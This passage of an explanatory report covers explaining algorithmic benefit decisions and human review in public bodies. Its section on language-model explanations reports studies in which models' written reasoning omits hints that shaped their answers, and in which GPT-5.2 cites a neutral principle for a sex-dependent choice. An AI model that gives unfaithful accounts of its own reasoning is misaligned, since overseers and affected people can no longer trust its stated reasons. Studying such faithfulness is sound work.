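It also leaves out two other changes that would each have kept the tenant below the threshold. The score would have been 57 without the irregular income and 50 without the address changes. Software that looks for the smallest change will pick the missing document, which added the fewest points. The tenant could then wrongly conclude that the document was the main reason, and would not learn that the address changes added twice as many points.

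Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out that a counterfactual can also make a mere correlation look like a cause, because people regularly use counterfactuals to express causes.

### A score that does not add up

In many learned models, the effect of one fact depends on the others. Suppose the model adds 43 points if an application shows address changes, irregular income, or both. The tenant's application shows both, so with the 20 base points and 12 for the missing document, the score is still 75. But it is no longer obvious how many of the 43 points are due to the address changes.

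One answer comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. Here, the facts are the players and the score is what they produce together. An analyst adds the facts to an empty file one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the score rises at each step:

Shapley value of a fact = average over all orders of [v(S with the fact) − v(S)]

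S is the set of facts already in the file, and v(S) is the score they produce. The address changes add 43 points when they come before the irregular income and nothing when they come after it, so their Shapley value is 21.5. The irregular income also gets 21.5. The missing document adds 12 in every order. Together with the base points, these values add up to 75.

An analyst could instead take the complete file and remove one fact at a time. Removing either the address changes or the irregular income leaves the score unchanged, because the other still adds the 43 points. The score falls only when the analyst removes the fact that a document is missing.

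| Fact | Points in the additive model | Shapley value in the second model | Points lost in the second model if only this fact is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address changes | 25 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Irregular income | 18 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Missing document | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the second model, the missing document is the least important reason according to Shapley values, which divide the whole score among the facts. It is the only reason when facts are removed one at a time, which shows what a single change would have done. Both calculations are correct. The methods agree in the additive model, but in the second model the choice between them determines which explanation the tenant reads.

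Common software packages also give conflicting explanations in practice. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes small changes to a case file, records how the score changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes earlier research in which these and other methods gave substantially different reasons for the same model's output, and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences.

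Even a single method can give different explanations for the same decision. An exact Shapley value requires the score for every combination of the other facts. With three facts in total, there are four combinations for each fact, but with 30 there are more than 500 million. SHAP therefore uses samples and fills in the "absent" facts with values from other people's files. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran it on the same models and people, using samples of 100 files. For one neural network trained on a large set of consumer credit data, the leading reason differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. On two much smaller data sets, the leading reason stayed the same in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Explanations also varied for some predictions made with very high confidence.

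Fixing the random sample so that the software always gives the same answer would only hide the variation. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread. For a letter to a tenant, a simpler rule might be enough: the municipality should not call a factor the main reason if another run would rank a different factor first.

### Should authorities use only models that people can read?

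An authority can avoid most of these problems by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a points table or a small decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such models should be the norm for high-stakes decisions. A simple explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some people's cases, and those people have no way of knowing.

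The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Loredan writes that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, outperforms simpler methods in many commercial applications. A loss of accuracy would hurt tenants as well as the budget. Among 10,000 honest applicants, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point would cut off rent money for 100 more people.

An authority can test on its own files whether an interpretable model is less accurate than a more complex one. Rudin argues that the difference is often small or non-existent for tables of meaningful facts, such as most benefit applications. Developers can also usually train many models that perform about equally well, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that interpretability can then guide the choice among them. It seems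 reasonable to expect a public body to show a real gain in accuracy before it accepts a model it can explain only approximately. This argument has limits, because a points table cannot summarise a doctor's letter. For language models, the practical question is which tasks to give them.

Applicants may not understand a model even if it is readable. Bell and colleagues compared a linear regression and a decision tree with an opaque model on public-policy tasks. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, recounts that the opaque model could be just as explainable, possibly because the readable ones overwhelmed people with information. This weakens the claim that simple models help lay people, but such models may still help courts, auditors and advisers, who can work through every line.

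### Evidence that should change the decision

If a decision letter mentions a missing document and the tenant sends it, the tenant has accepted the decision and changed the facts, which Freiesleben and colleagues call recourse. If the tenant had already sent the document, the decision was wrong from the start, and they call this situation contestation. They argue that research on explanations has concentrated on recourse.

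They also prove that common explanation methods give weak grounds for contesting a decision. Suppose the tenant learns that someone with an almost identical file would have kept their benefit. Similar people should normally get similar decisions, so the model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be in the other person's favour. Even if the two should have been treated alike, the counterfactual shows only that the model makes an error on the tenant's file or a similar one.

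Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an authority by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** If the document was in the file all along, the correct score is 63.
- **Facts the model ignored.** The tenant may have moved repeatedly because the municipality kept assigning them temporary housing.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the software company could have sold any of ten such models, six of which would suspend payment and four of which would not. If suspension is what the data justify, four models are wrong, and otherwise six are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this tenant.

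Wrong data is the easiest of these to prove, provided the municipality discloses the recorded values and not just the names of the factors. The tenant depends on the vendor for evidence of disagreement between models, and the vendor has little reason to look for it. Freiesleben and colleagues want authorities to report such disagreement and to let people try a limited number of alternative inputs. They believe the GDPR already gives people some rights to this evidence. A benefits agency would probably object that applicants could use the trial inputs to learn how to avoid checks.

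The framework takes the authority's aims and threshold as given, but a court does not have to accept them. It can hold that the statute does not allow the municipality to consider changes of address at all, however accurately the model counted them.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also works at the Dutch police's AI lab, distinguishes plausible explanations, which sound convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model arrived at its output. If a model proposes a suspension because of a tenant's changes of address but its explanation mentions only a missing document, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

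In an early study of older models, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to their questions, such as a suggested wrong answer. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the cues changed the models' answers without a corresponding change in their written reasoning.

Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning still often omits what influenced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models used a hint but mentioned it in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across 12 open-weight models. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research showing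 that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. This may not help with a short benefit file, which could be easy enough to assess without written reasoning.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result with a different test. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to answer questions about short descriptions, such as whether the person described earned more than $50,000, and to explain their answers. Other language models then had to predict what each model would answer if a few details changed. If a predictor gets 70 of 100 cases right without the explanation and 76 with it, the explanation has removed 6 of 30 mistakes, or 20 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the mistakes, depending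 on the model. A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than other models' explanations of its answers, even when those other models were stronger.

There is some evidence that language models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate record of how it got there. Both can be right if explanations are informative on average but unreliable in individual cases, though a tenant cares about their own case. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.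 An authority that gave reasons like these would be presenting unequal treatment as the application of a neutral rule.

Language models have particular trouble with counterfactuals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models what would have changed their answers and tested the replies in a new session. In a task on predicting income from age and education, the suggested change worked in 97 per cent of cases on average, but it was usually much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, it worked in only 36 per cent of cases.

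For the tenant, the first kind of reply would be "your payments would have continued if you had never moved, had a steady income and sent every document", which is true but doesn't help. The second might be "if you had moved one fewer time", which is more specific, but that change would not have been enough. The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. An official can test an explanation by making the suggested change to the file, submitting it again in a new session and seeing whether the proposal changes. The test has to be repeated because a language model can respond differently to the same file.

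How much this matters for a machine-drafted letter depends on where the reasons come from. If the municipality has already calculated the points and uses a language model only to write them out in sentences, an official can check the letter against them. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such texts may still leave out factors or invent causes, and recommend fixed output formats and a separate verification step. For a points table, an ordinary template would be safer and cheaper.

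If the language model itself proposed the suspension, there is no list to compare the letter with. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating the model's text as a set of arguments for a human to evaluate rather than a report of its reasoning. An official can adopt an argument after checking the facts and deciding that they justify the suspension. If the official signs the draft just because it sounds right, the municipality's official reasons will be a plausible explanation that nobody has checked.

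### What lay people understood

People may misread even an accurate explanation. Xuan and colleagues showed 200 online participants four types of explanation for two simple models and asked them to judge statements about each, some of which followed from the explanation and some of which went beyond it. Participants understood lists of important factors more easily than counterfactuals, but they were also more likely to infer things the lists did not show. Participants who did this were more confident than those who recognised what was missing. A clear list of points could therefore leave the tenant sure of something false, for example that a score of 75 means a 75 per cent probability of fraud. The municipality could prevent some of these misreadings by adding a sentence on what the score does not mean.

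How helpful people find an explanation does not always match how much it helps them. In four experiments with 731 participants, *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* compared counterfactuals with causal statements such as "because you asked for a high amount". Participants found the counterfactuals more helpful but did not predict the system's decisions more accurately with them. The counterfactuals did improve participants' own decisions.

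In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested how people use explanations. Participants advised fictional students who had been rejected for a paid internship and urgently needed the money. Some rejection letters gave a counterfactual, meaning one set of improvements that would have been enough, and others ranked the three most important skills. In the first experiment, with 100 people, the two kinds of letter led to similar numbers of successful reapplications. But when the course timetable made the suggested improvements slow to complete, participants with the ranked list found faster routes. They still liked the ranked list less. In another experiment, with 102 people, letters with two counterfactuals led to more successful reapplications than the list, but these were still slower when the timetable was unfavourable.

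The software in these experiments had no information about the timetable, just as the housing-benefit model has no information about a former landlord's refusal to supply a document. A letter that mentions only the document would leave this tenant with nothing to act on, but if it also listed their irregular income, they could clarify that instead. Listing two or three options with their points would probably help tenants more than giving only the smallest change.

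Few studies have used a real public-sector system. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained the Austrian job-seeker algorithm to 30 people through a written text, a conversation or an interactive display. All three were based on a flowchart that followed a fictional job seeker through the process. When asked, participants could explain the algorithm in their own words and discuss whether it was fair, but the quality of their arguments varied with how well they had understood the system. The study was too small to measure how much each format helped, and someone explained the algorithm to each participant individually, which few job centres could offer.

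### Trust without understanding

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports larger experiments that measured trust, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise the public. In the first experiment, with 717 people, some participants read how the system worked, some read why it had made its recommendation, and some read both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. According to an early summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), the increase was large and differed little between the types of explanation. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, telling participants what else they could do had a smaller effect.

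The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an authority could gain trust with a poor explanation. The greater willingness to follow advice is a benefit only if the advice is right.

The experiment *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* studied trust in decisions about a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. When Fang and colleagues repeated it in 2025, explanations again increased trust, according to FORRT's entry on the experiment in a catalogue of replications. Unlike in the original, trust also depended on whether people could access information about the algorithm.

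Studies that examined understanding separately from trust found little connection between the two. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) reports that people who better understood an explanation of a contact-tracing app were no more likely to trust the app. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a field test of an algorithm for allocating a budget, some participants trusted the process although parts of it confused them.

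The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in benefit decisions than other people were. A hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. An authority that tests its letters on a general online panel could therefore get too favourable a result.

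None of these experiments followed people who had received a real decision to see whether they found a mistake in their file or appealed. The French parents did find a mistake, the zero in their daughter's school record, but a persuasive text could make mistakes harder to spot. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found language models' explanations convincing even when the answer was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses Grote and Paulo's objection that interpreting an explanation may take statistical and specialist knowledge that lay people lack.

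Many benefit recipients, however, have help contesting decisions. *Humans in the contestability loop* (2026) describes an interface that researchers developed with social counsellors to help them understand and contest the results of a welfare-fraud detection system. A counsellor who sees dozens of suspension letters may notice that a change of address counted against the recipient in every case. The municipality could send the tenant a short letter with the recorded facts, the points and the deadline for objecting, and make the full calculation available to their adviser.

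## Do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes in experiments?

Before the municipality suspends a payment, the official has a chance to notice that the model is wrong. How many mistakes there are to notice depends largely on how rare incorrect applications are. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 applications contain incorrect information. The model flags 80 per cent of these, along with 10 per cent of the 9,800 correct ones. That makes 160 justified flags and 980 unjustified ones, so only 14 per cent of the flags are right:

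share of flags that are right = (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

The 0.02 is the base rate, the share of all applications that contain incorrect information. If the base rate were 20 per cent instead of 2, the same model would produce 1,600 justified and 800 unjustified flags, so two in three flags would be right.

The vendor could truthfully say that the model classifies 90 per cent of applications correctly, because it does not flag 8,820 of the correct applications. But 86 per cent of its flags are wrong, and an official who hears the vendor's figure may assume that nine in ten are right. Real systems can have a similar proportion of wrong flags. In the EU's screening of air passengers, at least five in six matches were wrong.

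The table shows what happens to the 1,140 flags under three kinds of review.

| What the official does | Justified suspensions | Unjustified suspensions | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Accepts 95% of flags regardless of merit | 152 | 931 | 14% |
| Accepts 90% of justified and 30% of unjustified flags | 144 | 294 | 33% |

Rejecting a few flags at random spares some tenants but leaves the share of justified suspensions at 14 per cent. To raise that share, the official has to tell justified flags from unjustified ones. An official who recognises 70 per cent of the unjustified flags still suspends about twice as many correct applications as incorrect ones, and has to overturn 62 per cent of all flags to achieve even that. The official never sees the 40 incorrect applications that the model missed.

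### Automation bias and selective adherence

Researchers first documented automation bias in fields such as aviation and health care. It can lead to an error of commission, such as suspending a tenant because the system reports a document missing when it is in the file, or to an error of omission, a failure to act because the system gave no warning. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement despite having clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

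An early experimental test by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, described in *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), suggested that officials do not defer to software the way pilots sometimes do. In the first of their three experiments in the Netherlands, 605 people received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, which contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

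The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. However, they ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had an unusually strong reason to distrust algorithms and watch for discrimination.

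These experiments found no automation bias, but they tested for it by comparing responses to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. People who followed bad advice from both equally often would therefore show no automation bias. It makes little difference to a tenant whether an official who followed an algorithm's bad advice would have believed a colleague just as readily.

Selective adherence also changes whose suspensions get corrected. For example, an official who thinks young people who move often are unreliable may sign their suspensions but look more carefully at the file of a retired couple with the same score. The municipality could then report a respectable number of corrections, even though few of them helped the people most exposed to the model's mistakes.

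Selten and colleagues tested whether police officers follow advice that goes against their professional judgement. In 2021, 124 Dutch officers read up to three scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the fleeing offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from interviews with police officers which place most officers would expect to be right, such as the one near the motorway after a cash-machine robbery.

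On a scale from 1 to 7, the officers' average trust in the advice was about 5.3 when it matched this expectation and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. If so, officers could correct a faulty system when its errors looked strange to them, but would miss errors that matched their prejudices. They might also reject good advice from a fair system because it surprised them.

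The experiment is better evidence about trust than about catching mistakes. The researchers classified the two places by what officers expected and did not establish where an offender had gone, so the officers' choices could not be right or wrong about the offender's location. Average trust in unexpected advice was also above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers included a group that received no advice but left it out of the analysis, so the published results do not show how many officers changed their minds because of the system.

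### Reviewing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a larger experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results as a measure of how well each person would do as an employee or a borrower.

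They then trained two versions of a model for hiring and two for lending. The "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

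The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate, but participants were no less likely to follow it than the fair version. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair version, and participants favoured men with the generic version. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

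Participants often rejected the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion. But the advice changed enough decisions to reverse the direction of gender discrimination, so an agency cannot infer from frequent overrides that its staff have cancelled out a model's bias.

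The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That conclusion is fair, but it does not mean the generic model would have done better alone. Participants often ignored its grades, so they probably weakened its strong preference for men. The experiment cannot show whether the warning helped, because everyone who used the generic model received it. It does show that people can know about a bias and still pass it on, which is discouraging for providers that hope to meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias with an on-screen notice.

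In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the system's, had been right. A benefits official who suspends a payment may get some feedback when the tenant objects, but may never hear about a payment they wrongly let continue.

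### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Experiments have also begun to test officials and other benefits workers with language models. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people claim benefits. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 53 to 100 per cent depending on the group.

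On average, caseworkers did better with even a mediocre chatbot than with none. The control group, which had no chatbot, answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, answered 57 per cent correctly, and those with the most accurate, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, answered 76 per cent correctly. A typical answer took 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without.

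However, on the questions for which the researchers had prepared both right and wrong advice, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 75 per cent of these right, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got about 30 per cent right. Many caseworkers therefore got questions wrong that they would probably have answered correctly on their own.

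Caseworkers also failed to use good advice fully. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot answered only 65 per cent correctly, although they could have scored 100 per cent by copying it. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". They found almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate caseworkers thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy. Caseworkers reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

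This combination resembles an official who accepts a fixed share of flags regardless of merit, although caseworkers must have rejected wrong suggestions somewhat more often than right ones, because on easy questions they got 85 per cent right when the suggestion was right. If an official did about as well with the housing-benefit model, rejecting 30 per cent of unjustified flags and 15 per cent of justified ones, the municipality would still suspend 686 correct applications along with 136 incorrect ones. The share of suspensions that were justified would rise only from 14 to 17 per cent.

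The caseworkers advise clients and do not decide on benefits themselves. Government staff specialise in fewer programmes and have more training on SNAP, so they might be better at rejecting wrong suggestions. On the other hand, Gosciak and colleagues chose high-quality suggestions, and the caseworkers did not have to write prompts. The real chatbot that inspired the study was 85 per cent accurate on the multiple-choice questions, but only 76 per cent on a subset that the researchers rewrote as open questions, which are closer to what clients ask.

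### Does adding a human improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much like the official in the invented case.

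People working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text, the average effect was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns:

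| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who can barely recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong about one. If this is right, an official who has to judge a score without seeing the file is poorly placed to correct it, while one who can compare the tax record with the application may improve on the model.

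The same team has since automated its method in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find and evaluate experiments involving generative AI. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers, and they showed the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The team itself checked only 30 papers at each of three stages, so the data may contain errors. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

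Neither average is enough to decide whether a municipality should keep its officials. The experiments score performance with measures such as accuracy or speed, and the averages do not separate the two possible mistakes, wrongly stopping a tenant's rent money and paying an incorrect claim. A model that never flagged anybody would be right about 98 per cent of the 10,000 applications, but it would miss every incorrect claim. Reviewers can also be useful in ways that accuracy does not measure, such as by listening to the tenant.

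### Do explanations help reviewers?

The evidence that explanations help officials recognise bad reasons for a high score is weaker than one might expect. In the Dutch police experiment, half of the recommendations came with a short explanation, for example that suspects in such robberies often flee by motorway. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed a small effect, but doubt that it would matter much in practice.

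A later experiment on predictive policing, reported in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), compared text, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and lay people. The combined form increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and none of the explanations helped participants place an appropriate amount of trust in the system. This is worrying because a reviewer's job includes distrusting the system when it is wrong.

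The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002). The later analysis covers generative AI, whose explanations may be easier to read than a list of numerical weights. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that comparisons between experiments with and without explanations are exploratory, since the experiments may also differ in other ways.

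Reviewers with AI advice can also show a larger gain in accuracy over people working alone while catching fewer of the system's errors. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is right about 900 of them. Reviewers who follow 80 per cent of its advice, regardless of merit, make 740 correct decisions: 720 in which they accept good advice and 20 in which they reject bad advice. Now suppose a persuasive explanation leads them to follow 95 per cent, still regardless of merit. They make 860 correct decisions but catch only 5 of the system's 100 errors instead of 20, so their review is a weaker safeguard against those errors.

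The calculation turns out differently for the official who reviews flags, because most flags are wrong. An explanation that only made the official more willing to follow the model would then also reduce accuracy. To help, an explanation has to include something the official can check against the file, such as a document's arrival date as recorded in the model's data.

### Why the results conflict

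The findings disagree partly because researchers made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser, Selten and colleagues compared expected with unexpected advice, and Gosciak and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. An official could trust software no more than a colleague and still be misled by it, so researchers can find no automation bias in one experiment and large losses from wrong suggestions in another.

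Whether reviewers catch mistakes also depends on the task. A police officer choosing an interception point can draw on training and experience to see at a glance that a recommendation is implausible. The caseworkers had to apply rules that many of them rarely used, and only 4 per cent said they were very familiar with the material. General expertise in a field may not be enough, since years of experience were only weakly linked to higher scores. Knowing something about the particular case that contradicts the advice probably matters more.

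According to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. The experiments differ from officials' work in both respects. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had a financial incentive to choose well, but they did not have to justify a rejection to anyone. An official's decision can come before a court, although pressure from a manager who counts finished files may be more immediate.

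Whether reviewers know the error rate could explain some of the rest. The caseworkers had to guess how good their chatbot was, and guessed badly. An official who knows that only 14 per cent of flags are right has more reason to check each one, and less reason to simply sign, than one who has heard only that the model is 90 per cent accurate. But knowing the error rate may not be enough. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people how confident the AI was made no significant difference. Confidence in a single output is not the same as the share of flags that are right, but an official given either figure still wouldn't know which flags are wrong.

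### From a vignette to an office with a backlog

Vignettes, short invented cases that researchers vary in a controlled way, are good at showing that a name or a wrong suggestion can change a decision. Two officials can receive the same file with different names on it, or with and without a score. Because the versions are assigned at random, anything else is unlikely to explain a difference in their answers. An agency's own records rarely allow such a comparison, because the files with high scores differ from the others in many ways.

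These experiments are much less reliable for predicting how often reviewers will catch an algorithm's mistakes in an office. The police officers in Selten's experiment read at most three scenarios, the bank and personnel staff compared 12 pairs, and the caseworkers answered 45 questions. The official in the invented case signs almost that many suspensions in a morning and has a similar number the next day. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs where people have long used highly reliable systems, so an experiment that introduces a new system for half an hour may miss it. They recommend field experiments, partly because real officers work in teams and often have to decide quickly.

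The results for inattentive caseworkers give some idea of how a backlog might affect human review. In the chatbot experiment, 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because competing demands on attention are part of the job. The caseworkers who failed were less accurate than the others, but the difference was not significant.

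Review can also be easier in an office than in an experiment. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use search engines or other tools, and participants in vignette studies have only the information on the page. An official can telephone the tenant, ask a colleague or look up the document that is supposedly missing. These checks might catch many of the 980 unjustified flags, but an official who reviews forty files in a four-hour morning has six minutes for each.

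Mistakes also have different consequences for experiment participants and officials. Participants who were paid for good choices lost about as much by wrongly rejecting advice as by wrongly accepting it. For an official, wrongly following the model may be safer, since a wrong suspension can look like normal procedure, while an official who overrode a flag and let an incorrect payment continue may have to explain why. An experiment could reproduce this imbalance by penalising participants more for wrongly rejecting advice than for wrongly accepting it. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural public administration, calls for more behavioural research on how civil servants use AI, and such an experiment would be a useful place to start.

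## How has human review worked in real public bodies?

Agencies' records show what officials did in thousands of real cases, which no experiment can show. But few agencies publish how often officials override the software, and fewer still have checked whether officials were right to follow or override it.

### Job seekers in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began to divide unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers in a program, which added up points and assigned a profile. The questions sounded open, but each had a fixed set of possible answers. There were 22 for the question about what mainly kept the person from returning to work, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The program put 2 per cent of the unemployed in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the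 third.

The profile determined what help a person could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska find in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of labour market programmes and that they had no right of appeal. The clerk was therefore the only safeguard. Clerks met the person and could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to ministry figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015.

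That figure probably understates the clerks' influence, because they also entered the answers. A clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could choose a reply that led there, and this would not have been counted as an override. Panoptykon obtained the questions and scoring rules from the ministry after a court dispute, and *Poland*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that some unemployed people also used them to game the result.

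Poland abolished the profiling in 2019. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal had objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out which data job centres could collect. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on the clerks' review, so the ruling is of little help in judging how carefully they should have worked.

### Childcare benefits and student grants in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. An official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The official therefore had to look for a problem in the file without knowing what had raised the score, and could hardly discount the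 effect of nationality.

Officials also did much harm without the model, so an override rate would not explain much of what went wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that they had stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without first establishing whether each family was entitled to the money. Officials also reclaimed a full year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The administrative courts accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019. More human involvement would not have helped families whose files went to officials already convinced of fraud.

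A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The tax administration no longer uses the model, but the state is still compensating parents.

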